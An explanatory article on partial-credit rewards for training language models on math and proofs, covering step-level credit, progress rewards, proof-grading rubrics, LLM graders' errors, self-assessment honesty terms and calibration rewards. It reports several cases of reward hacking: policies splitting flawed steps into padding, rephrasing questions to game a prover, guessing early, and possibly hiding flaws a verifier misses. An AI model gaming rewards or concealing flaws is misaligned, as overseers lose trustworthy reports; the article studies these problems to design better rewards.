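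They also checked whether these openings were worth keeping. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, their model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. But this comparison favours the openings, because the model got 32 continuations from each one, or up to about a thousand more tries at a problem it had previously tried 32 times.

The VPPO method gives every token in a correct solution a value of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the first mistake get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then averages the token values within each solution, averages those results across the group, and subtracts the group average from each token's value. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

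Suppose a group has one right solution and three wrong ones, each wrong one being correct for the first third of its length. The right solution has an average reward of 1 and each wrong one 0.17, so the group's average is 0.375. Tokens in the right solution get an advantage of +0.625, tokens in the correct openings get +0.125, and tokens after the mistakes get −0.375. If all four solutions are wrong in this way, tokens in the openings get +0.33 and the rest get −0.17, so the policy still receives an update.

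Two older methods also give credit for correct steps, but they add it to the reward for the whole response. One averages the step grader's scores and combines the average with the result of the final-answer check. The other raises the reward of a wrong solution according to the share of its steps that come before the first mistake. In both, the mistake gets the same advantage as the steps before it. Liu and colleagues compared all these methods on eight sets of math problems.

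| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Average step score added | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Share of steps before the first mistake | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Crediting the whole response for its correct steps did worse than ignoring those steps in five of the six comparisons. Crediting only the steps before the mistake gained between 1.4 and 1.9 points over GRPO. Some of that gain could come from omitting the division, but the contrast with the whole-response methods is a good reason not to credit bad steps for the good ones.

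The policy also learned to exploit the reward, because VPPO's step grader works on numbered steps that the policy itself writes. At first, the policy split one large step containing an error into many small ones, most of them correct, so that more of its text came before the first mistake. The researchers reduced this by withholding credit from the last part of each correct opening, a stretch as long as the question, so padding just before the mistake usually earned nothing.

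Stopping at the first mistake is harsher than the follow-through marks that British examiners give. On the jar problem, the answer "64 − 16 = 58" goes wrong in its first line, so it gets no credit for correctly turning the result into a fraction. The unfinished answer contains no false step, so the basic rule, applied literally, would credit all of it, even though a correct step doesn't always bring the solution nearer.

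### Why restating a step should earn nothing

If a grader gives 0.1 for every correct step, a policy could collect reward by repeating itself. It could write that 48 sweets are not red, check that 48 + 16 = 64, and then write both lines again. Each line is true, and ten of them earn as much as a right answer. The milestone reward for the AIME problem had a penalty of 0.3 for repeating the same reasoning, but it relied on a language model to detect the repetition.

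Ng, Harada and Russell described a more general remedy in 1999, called *potential-based reward shaping*. A function Φ (phi), the potential, assigns a number to each state, which here means the text written so far. A step then earns its ordinary reward plus the change in potential:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here r_t is the ordinary reward for step t, and s_t and s_{t+1} are the states before and after that step. This version omits the general formula's discount on later rewards.

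If the potential is 0 at the start and 0.5 once the policy has found that 48 sweets are not red, the policy earns 0.5 when it first states this. Repeating it earns nothing, because the potential stays the same. If the policy abandons the result and later recovers it, it loses 0.5 and then gains it back. Gains and losses from detours cancel, so the total bonus for the solution is the final potential minus the starting potential.

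Every finished answer must have the same final potential, usually zero, to guarantee that the bonuses don't change which policy is best. An answer that stops at 48 therefore gains 0.5 for finding the number and loses 0.5 when it ends, so strict shaping gives a near miss no credit overall. The temporary bonus can still help training identify useful steps sooner. But ordinary GRPO gives one advantage to the whole response, so the gain and loss cancel and shaping has no effect.

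### Could another model finish from here?

One natural choice of potential is the chance of reaching the right answer from the current point. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step by how much it changes that chance. They argue against measuring a step's correctness, because restating the question is correct but useless, while a false start may help a policy find the right approach.

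The researchers measured the chance of success from each point in a solution by having a second model, the *prover*, try to finish it. Using the policy's own chance of success would add nothing in theory, because reinforcement learning on final answers already favours steps that raise it. For a problem the policy almost never solves, that chance also stays near zero whatever the policy writes.

A very strong prover is no better, because it can succeed from almost any step. A good step might raise the policy's own chance of success from 10% to 30%. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the policy make several attempts and count a success if any is right.

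| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.0% | 30.0% | 20.0 points |
| Best of 4 | 34.4% | 76.0% | 41.6 points |
| Best of 32 | 96.6% | about 100% | 3.4 points |

A prover with four attempts shows the value of this step twice as clearly as the policy's own chance of success does, but a prover with 32 attempts barely shows it. Four attempts also worked best in the experiments on choosing among partial solutions. A prover can even be weaker than the policy it helps train, as long as it separates the policy's good steps from its bad ones.

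It also matters that the reward measures how much a step changes a strong prover's chance of success. When the researchers instead rewarded each step for the prover's chance of success after it, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could solve the problem from the rephrased question, so the policy received a high reward without making progress.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models of two sizes with the final-answer reward plus this progress reward. The resulting policies were more than 7 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the final-answer reward alone, and they matched the accuracy of those policies with about a sixth as much training. The trained policy could also solve more of the problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. The smaller Gemma model was the best prover for both sizes, although the policies soon overtook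 it during training.

A solution's progress rewards add up to the final result minus the prover's chance of success at the start. A wrong solution therefore has a negative total, because its losses at some steps outweigh its gains at others. Training applies each gain or loss to the step that caused it, so good steps in a wrong solution still get credit. The method takes a lot of compute, because a model has to attempt many continuations to learn to estimate the chances. It also needs a final answer to check, which proofs usually lack.

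### Matching points in a reference solution

A less resource-intensive way to measure progress is to compare the policy's working with one complete solution. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) list the solution's *reasoning points*, intermediate results that later work can use without repeating the steps that led to them. On the AIME problem, these could be the factorization, the count of 67, the count of 51 and the final answer, 117.

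A judge reads the policy's response in segments and counts how many points it has reached by the end of each one. The reward for segment t is the increase in that count:

$$\hat r_t = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

Here φ(s) is the number of reference points reached in the text s. As with potential-based shaping, repeating a result earns nothing, and the rewards add up to the number of points reached by the end. Unlike strict shaping, this method doesn't deduct those rewards if the policy fails, so a response that reaches three of four points and then gives a wrong answer keeps credit for all three.

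This could put a wrong answer ahead of a right one. A policy that finds 117 by listing the pairs directly, without the factorization or the two separate counts, would reach only the last point. Fu and colleagues avoid this by treating a point as reached once the policy has reached everything that depends on it. Every point leads to the final answer, so a right answer earns all four, whatever route the policy took.

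They proved that the same policies then earn the most under this reward as under the final-answer reward, assuming that some policy can solve the problem essentially every time. Without that assumption, this reward can again favour a safe near miss over a risky attempt at a full solution. If one approach always earns three of four points and another solves the problem 60% of the time but otherwise earns none, the first averages 3 points and the second 2.4. The final-answer reward would favour the second.

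### Why longer problems need more credit along the way

Fu and colleagues also calculated each reward's *signal-to-noise ratio*, the size of the average training update relative to how much updates vary by chance. If the ratio halves, the trainer needs about four times as many samples for an equally reliable update. In their simplified setting, a problem has n points, and the policy reaches each one with probability p once it has the results that point depends on.

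- With a reward for the final answer only, the ratio is proportional to p^(n/2).
- With credit for the points given to the whole response, it is proportional to 1/√n.
- With credit given to each segment, it falls no faster than 1/log n, and it grows like √n if the points don't depend on each other.

Suppose p is 0.5 and the number of points rises from 8 to 16. The ratio for the final-answer reward drops to a sixteenth, so training needs about 256 times as many samples. With credit for the whole response, it needs about twice as many. With credit for each segment, it needs about half as many in the best case, because a longer response gives more separate chances to learn.

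In real reasoning, the chance of success varies from point to point, so the researchers tested the idea on GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems with a chosen number of steps between the given facts and the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each method on 400 million tokens. The table shows the share of problems the model solved after training.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
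|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical soundness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| How likely the reasoning makes the reference answer | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Points reached, credited to the whole response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

At length 8, crediting each segment was no better than rewarding the final answer. Crediting the whole response helped, but rewarding reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable worked best. At length 16, rewarding the final answer hardly improved accuracy, while crediting each segment raised it to 41.5%. At length 24, only crediting each segment made much difference. The comparison covers a fixed amount of training, so rewarding the final answer might have caught up with more training.

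Rewarding logically sound segments did worse than rewarding the final answer at every length. This fits Setlur and colleagues' objection that correct steps may not be useful.

These word problems suit point matching because the software that generates them also supplies the exact intermediate results. A language model still has to judge whether a response has reached each one. Fu and colleagues tested their judge by giving a policy longer and longer parts of the reference solution and letting it continue. If the points measure progress, the policy's success rate should rise with the number of points the judge counts. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86, compared with 0.77 when the judge used a standard rubric prompt. This check is useful for any partial score because it tests whether responses with more credit are closer to success.

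### Competition problems and early guesses

The results on competition mathematics were less clear. The table shows single-attempt accuracy after training on problems with solutions written by a Gemini model.

| Reward | Held-out problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 51.0% | 34.6% |
| Final answer only | 44.1% | 56.0% | 35.4% |
| Logical soundness of each segment | 45.1% | 54.2% | 36.7% |
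| How likely the reasoning makes the reference answer | 46.1% | 56.9% | 35.8% |
| Point matching | 45.9% | 53.5% | 37.9% |

Point matching scored highest on HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, but lower than the final-answer reward on AIME. Each set has only 30 problems, so both differences from the final-answer reward amount to less than one problem. Point matching did at least avoid the harm of training the model to imitate the same reference solutions word for word, which lowered its AIME score to 9.8%.

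The method looked more useful on problems chosen to be almost impossible for the policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had failed all 16 attempts at each one, with up to 8,000 tokens per attempt. The final-answer reward gives almost no signal on such problems. Point matching did better on them than the strongest alternative, which starts the policy partway through a reference solution.

There, the policy trained with a 4,000-token limit did better than the one trained with 8,000 when both were tested with 16,000. The policy with the higher limit had learned to stop reasoning early and guess. Fu and colleagues suggest that this policy could sometimes reach the answer within 8,000 tokens, so it was under pressure to finish in time. The policy with the lower limit never reached the answer in training, so it could earn reward only by making progress.

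The rule that a right answer earns full points probably adds to this pressure, because a lucky guess earns as much as a complete solution. But removing the rule would penalize policies that solve a problem in their own way. Rewarding only the final answer has the same weakness, and the researchers expect that it could also teach a policy to guess when the limit is tight.

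## How should a nearly correct proof be graded, and should admitting the gap count?

A proof has no final number for a program to check, so a grader has to judge the argument itself. Proof assistants such as Lean can do this with certainty if someone writes the proof in a formal language, but they only accept or reject it. Developers use language models to grade proofs written in ordinary prose, and have to tell them how much credit to give a nearly correct argument.

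### One proof on three scales

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a small model to write olympiad proofs. One of their problems concerns a sequence that starts at 1. Each later term is the number of divisors of the previous term, plus a fixed whole number c. If c is 2, the sequence runs 1, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5 and so on. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats, whatever c is. A proof can go like this:

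1. A number m has at most m/2 + 1 divisors.
2. Each term is therefore at most half the previous term, plus c + 1.
3. It follows that no term is ever larger than 2c + 2.
4. Only finitely many values are possible, so some value comes up twice. Each term depends only on the one before it, so everything after that value repeats too.

Qu and colleagues mark proofs from 0 to 7 with a separate rubric for each problem. For this problem, the rubric gives 1 point for the first step and 2 for each of the others, but caps the total at 5 if the proof doesn't explain why a value must come up twice.

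In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) use the same three scores for every problem. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap gets 0.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems for testing models. Its guidelines give 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for a mostly wrong one with some relevant results, and 0 for the rest. Human graders may still use any whole number from 0 to 7.

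The table shows how each scale would probably mark four attempts, as a share of full marks.

| Attempt | Rubric with checkpoints | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 7, 6, 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps 1 to 3, then asserts that the sequence repeats | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 0.43 | 0 | 0.14 |
| States step 1 without proof | 0.14 | 0 | 0 or 0.14 |

The scales differ most in how they score a proof that stops halfway. Suppose a policy can always complete the first two steps, but could instead try a different approach that earns nothing if it fails. Under the checkpoint rubric, the new approach earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 43% of the time. Under the 7, 6, 1 and 0 scale, it must succeed more than 14% of the time, and under the three-score scale, any chance of success is enough. Olympiad examiners grade much as the last two scales do, rarely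 giving scores in the middle of the range.

A finer scale helps when choosing among finished proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 16 proofs by OpenAI's o3 model for each of 29 problems, on a scale from 0 to 7. Automatic graders then picked the best proof for each problem. The proofs picked by the paper's own grader, ProofGrader, which scores from 0 to 7, averaged 4.14 points. Those picked by a grader that only judged proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and perfect choices would have averaged 4.62.

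A binary grader can't rank two proofs that it gives the same grade. But ProofGrader also combined five runs and used a reference solution and a marking scheme, so the finer scale may not explain the whole difference. The experiment also doesn't show which scale makes a better reward.

### Training with proof scores

Shao and colleagues first trained a grader, which they call a verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. The verifier had to list a proof's flaws and predict the expert's score. Its reward was

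$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's prediction.

This reward also gives the verifier partial credit, and it favours the middle score. If the verifier assigns equal probability to 0, 0.5 and 1, predicting 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.67, while predicting 0 or 1 earns 0.5. Language models grading school science answers already tend to choose the middle label when an answer is hard to judge, and this reward could strengthen that tendency.

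The verifier could also predict the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its score predictions remained as accurate as before.

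Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's scores to train a model to write proofs. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't rest on the verifier's own scores. The results depend on a large search, which started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and ran for up to 16 rounds of revision. They did not train a comparison model with only 0 and 1 as scores, so we don't know how much the half mark contributed.

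Qu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used reinforcement learning with rubric scores as the reward. The table gives the model's scores as percentages of full marks. ProofBench, made by Ma and colleagues, is separate from IMO-ProofBench. IMO-AnswerBench tests only final answers.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
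|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitating proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench and 10 on final answers, but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench. Qu and colleagues say rubrics give dense feedback when success is rare, which is the usual argument for partial credit. But they report no run with a binary reward, and there are reasons to think one might have done well.

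Successes were not very sparse. The researchers removed problems that the original model either never solved or solved at least 70% of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, only 2% to 3% of the remaining problems produced no success. If "success" means a complete proof, a binary reward would have had something to reinforce on nearly every problem.

The imitation stage had also left the model prone to rambling, often for hundreds of thousands of tokens, and early in reinforcement learning about 60% of its attempts ran past the length limit. Training shortened its answers, so some of the gain may come from simply finishing the proof, which a binary reward could also have taught. Training also added a separate model that summarized the policy's work so that the policy could continue from the summary, so the rubric was not the only change.

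### Where language models misjudge proofs

Language models are fairly good at recognizing a complete proof but much worse at judging how far an incomplete one got, which is what partial credit depends on.

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of proofs that people had already marked. One set had 90 of the model's own attempts at problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other came from MathArena, a website where human judges mark models' solutions to recent contests. When given only the problem and the proof, the model gave too many points to proofs worth 0 to 4, and it almost never gave fewer than 3 points to a proof with partial progress. It was more accurate on proofs worth 5 or more.

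The researchers then had the grader find a published solution similar to the proof, break that solution into main steps, and divide the seven points among those steps. The table shows the average error in points.

| Grading method | MathArena | Olympiad proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| With a similar solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| With a similar solution and a rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
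| With a rubric based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Same average mark for every proof | 1.87 | 1.68 |

Without extra material, the grader had a larger average error than if it had given every proof the same mark. It still ranked them reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.66 on MathArena, mainly because it could tell complete proofs from the rest. On those proofs, the rubric helped far more than the published solution did. Averaging several gradings by the same method did not consistently help, so most of the error was not random.

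Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with o3 as the grader. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 overscored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. With both, its average error over all proofs fell from 1.68 to 0.96 points. Most of that improvement came from the marking scheme, but a different scheme for the same problem made the grader less accurate, even when the same model had written it from the same prompt. So some of the grader's apparent good judgment is agreement with one particular way of dividing the points.

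They also looked at 50 proofs on which ProofGrader's runs differed from the experts by at least two points. Its scores were too high about as often as they were too low. It gave too many points to proofs that followed the structure of the rubric or used impressive machinery, even when a central claim was false, and it sometimes treated a fatal error as a minor gap in justification. It gave too few points when it required proof of tiny steps or took marks off twice for the same flaw.

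Deducting repeatedly for one error in a proof is like penalizing Ana three times for one bad subtraction. It isn't always clear, though, when a second deduction is wrong. An examiner may reasonably refuse credit for a false lemma and for two later steps that depend on it. But if those steps would work with a corrected lemma, deducting for them punishes the same mistake again.

A rubric can also give credit for a lemma that the policy states without proving. Under the rubric for the divisor problem, a solution earns the first point for stating *or* proving that m has at most m/2 + 1 divisors, and the grader deducts nothing for a missing proof. This does little harm in a complete solution, where the inequality is easy to check. In a failed one, it lets the policy earn a point for writing down a known fact. Shao and colleagues take the stricter view that a proof that cites a result from a paper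 can't get full marks unless it also proves that result.

Luong and colleagues found that their automatic grader most often confused "incorrect" with "partial". This mistake changes a proof's score by only one point out of seven, so it has little effect on a model's average. Over 30 problems, the grader's averages correlated with human averages at 0.96 on the easier half of IMO-ProofBench and 0.93 on the harder half. Judging single proofs was much harder. In a separate test with 1,000 proofs and no reference solutions, the most accurate model, o3, put 54% into the right one of four categories, compared with about 25% for guessing.

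Newer models still have this problem. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 48 flawed proofs from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each proof, they chose a target mark and inserted errors that should lower the score to that mark, such as a logical gap or a theorem used where it doesn't apply. The proofs are hard to grade because most of the text still reads like a correct solution.

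They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalizes large differences more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model in the main test reached 0.70 with the experts, even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. Some smaller models did worse with this material because they could not follow the reference solution.

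Ospanov and colleagues also tried a different grading method, in which the model first writes a case for each mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair the cases are, returning more often to the promising ones. The table compares this method with taking the most common mark from 16 ordinary gradings. A positive bias means the model gave too many points on average.

| Model | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, new method | Bias, ordinary | Bias, new method |
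|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

The new method nearly removed Kimi-K2.5's tendency to give too many points, but the model's agreement with the experts stayed low. A grader can give the right number of points on average and still give them to the wrong proofs. These figures are rough because they come from 48 proofs from six problems. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than the four in the table, and their proofs may also be harder to grade.

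### When a policy trains against the grader

Many grading mistakes average out in a test of finished models, but training amplifies them because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the grader overrates.

Suppose a rollout group contains an honest partial proof worth 3 points and a polished but false one worth 0. If the grader gives the false proof 4, the update makes similar proofs more likely. Later groups then contain more of them, so the grader makes the mistake more often. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this with medical rubrics, where stronger graders rejected a growing share of the policy's newly earned credits.

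A grader that is equally generous to every proof does no harm under GRPO, since the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Qu and colleagues chose their grader with this in mind, measuring its errors only after subtracting each problem's average mark. But the graders in these studies were mainly generous to weak proofs. A complete proof still gets the highest mark in its group, but when a group has no complete proof, the grader's errors can determine which failed proof the policy learns from.

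GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight proofs in a group are worthless and the grader mistakenly marks one "partial", that proof's one point out of seven gives it the same advantage a complete proof would get in its place. This confusion hardly affected the averages on IMO-ProofBench, but it can have a large effect in training.

Strict grading is one defence. Qu and colleagues compared five prompts for their grader, GPT-OSS-20B. The most accurate prompt, which instructed the grader to follow the rubric closely and penalize departures from it, had an average error of 1.21 points, against 1.36 to 1.57 for the others. But a grader with such a prompt may mark down a valid proof that takes a different approach from the rubric, and a policy trained on those marks could learn to avoid unusual methods.

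They also had an experienced evaluator read a sample of the trained model's proofs, and found no clear sign that the model was gaming the grader. The evaluator agreed on most problems with the marks from Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger grader than the one used in training, and disagreed strongly on one. This is reassuring about the quality of the proofs, though the sample was small.

Shao and colleagues updated their verifier as the policy improved. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and the meta-verifier checked by vote whether the reported flaws were real. A proof got the label 1 only if no analysis found a confirmed flaw. If enough confirmed analyses supported the lowest score given, that score became the label. Unclear cases went to human experts or were dropped. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling completely, and spot checks agreed well with expert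 judgment. Running many analyses can catch flaws that the verifier detects only occasionally. A proof with a flaw that it never detects would still get the label 1, and the next verifier would learn from that label.

### Credit for admitting a flaw

An incomplete proof is more useful to a reader if its author points out the gap, but models tend not to do this. When Shao and colleagues asked their policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it usually called the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

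They therefore made honesty part of the reward. The policy had to follow each proof with a self-assessment, including a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If the response had the required format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

- s is the verifier's score for the proof.
- s′ is the score that the policy gave its own proof.
- m is the quality of the self-assessment, from 0 to 1, including whether the flaws it reports are real.

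The table shows the highest reward for each combination, with m equal to 1.

| Verifier's score | Policy claims 1 | Policy claims 0.5 | Policy claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

If the verifier gives 0.5 to the attempt at the divisor problem that never explains why a value must come up twice, the proof itself earns 0.38. The policy earns another 0.24 if it correctly reports the gap, for a total of 0.62. If it calls the proof perfect, the total is at most 0.50, and probably less, because an assessment that overlooks the gap should get a low value of m. A failed proof earns 0.24 if the policy admits the failure and nothing if the policy calls the proof perfect.

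This reward gives a policy that always assesses itself accurately no extra incentive to fail and confess. Its reward is 0.76s + 0.24. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the 0.24, and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the 0.76. The advantages are therefore the same as if the policy had been scored on its proofs alone. The incentive to write a safe half-credit proof doesn't grow either, since a risky attempt at a complete one still has a higher expected reward when it succeeds more than half the time.

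The honesty term changes the update when only some responses in a group are honest. If all eight proofs fail and the policy admits it in four of them, the honest responses get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Without the honesty term, the group would give no update. The policy can thus learn to recognize failure even on problems too hard for it to learn any mathematics from. It doesn't learn to try harder on them, because giving up at once earns the same 0.24 as a serious attempt that fails, as long as the policy admits the failure.

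The scheme also depends on the verifier finding the flaw. Suppose a proof has a gap, but the verifier misses it and gives a score of 1. A policy that reports the gap and rates its proof 0.5 then earns at most 0.88, while one that leaves it out can earn 1.00. A verifier that over-scores flawed proofs would therefore train the policy to hide the flaws the verifier misses. This is a stronger reason to worry about over-scoring than the lost accuracy alone.

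The finished model's self-assessments seemed useful. It made 32 separate attempts at each of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, revising each attempt until it gave itself full marks or ran out of rounds. The proofs it rated highest got clearly better scores from the verifier than its average proof, and more rounds of revision raised the average. When it failed to solve a contest problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. Shao and colleagues did not train a version without the honesty term, so these results don't show how much of the skill came from that term. The model had also started out as a verifier, which gave it practice in finding faults.

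### Scoring a stated probability

A self-assessment of 0, 0.5 or 1 shows little about the policy's confidence. Suppose the policy expects its proof to be either complete or worthless. Leaving m aside, it gets the most expected reward by claiming 1 whenever it judges a complete proof more likely than not, so it makes the same claim at 60% confidence as at 99%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state a probability instead. Their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), is for questions with a checkable answer. The policy gives an answer and its confidence q, from 0 to 1, that the answer is right. The reward is

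$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to check their predictions.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Suppose the policy's answer has a 60% chance of being right. The policy earns 0.36 on average if it states 0.6, but only 0.20 if it claims to be certain. Stating the true probability always earns the highest average reward, which equals the square of that probability. A policy that reports honestly can therefore raise its average reward only by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

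Some honest scoring rules lack this second property. The logarithmic score also makes the true probability the best one to state, but it sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. If it replaced the Brier score here, the answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn −0.07 on average. A policy could do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues proved that the Brier score avoids this problem, as do other rules with a suitable limit on the penalty.

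They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, with one or both paragraphs removed from two thirds of the questions. *Calibration error* in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy at that confidence level. The last two columns are averages over six tests on other subjects.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
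|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more accurate, with almost no loss in right answers. When one of the model's right answers was paired with one of its wrong ones, the right answer had the higher confidence about 69% of the time after RLCR, but no more often than chance after training with the binary reward. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the binary reward.

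Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict when the binary-reward model was right, which requires running two models instead of one. The second model did nearly as well as RLCR on the original kind of question, with a calibration error of 0.07, but its error on the other tests was 0.24. RLCR's error on those tests was still large, at 0.21, so its stated confidence is much less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

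RLCR gives no credit for a near miss. A wrong answer earns at most 0, however good the working, and a right answer earns at least 0. The policy can therefore gain from admitting doubt, but a wrong answer never earns more than a right one. The same formula could score a policy's confidence in a whole proof if a grader decided whether the proof was complete, which is the judgment language models make best. But a single probability would not show the reader where the gap is. The policy would also have to describe the flaw, and a grader would have to check that the description is true.
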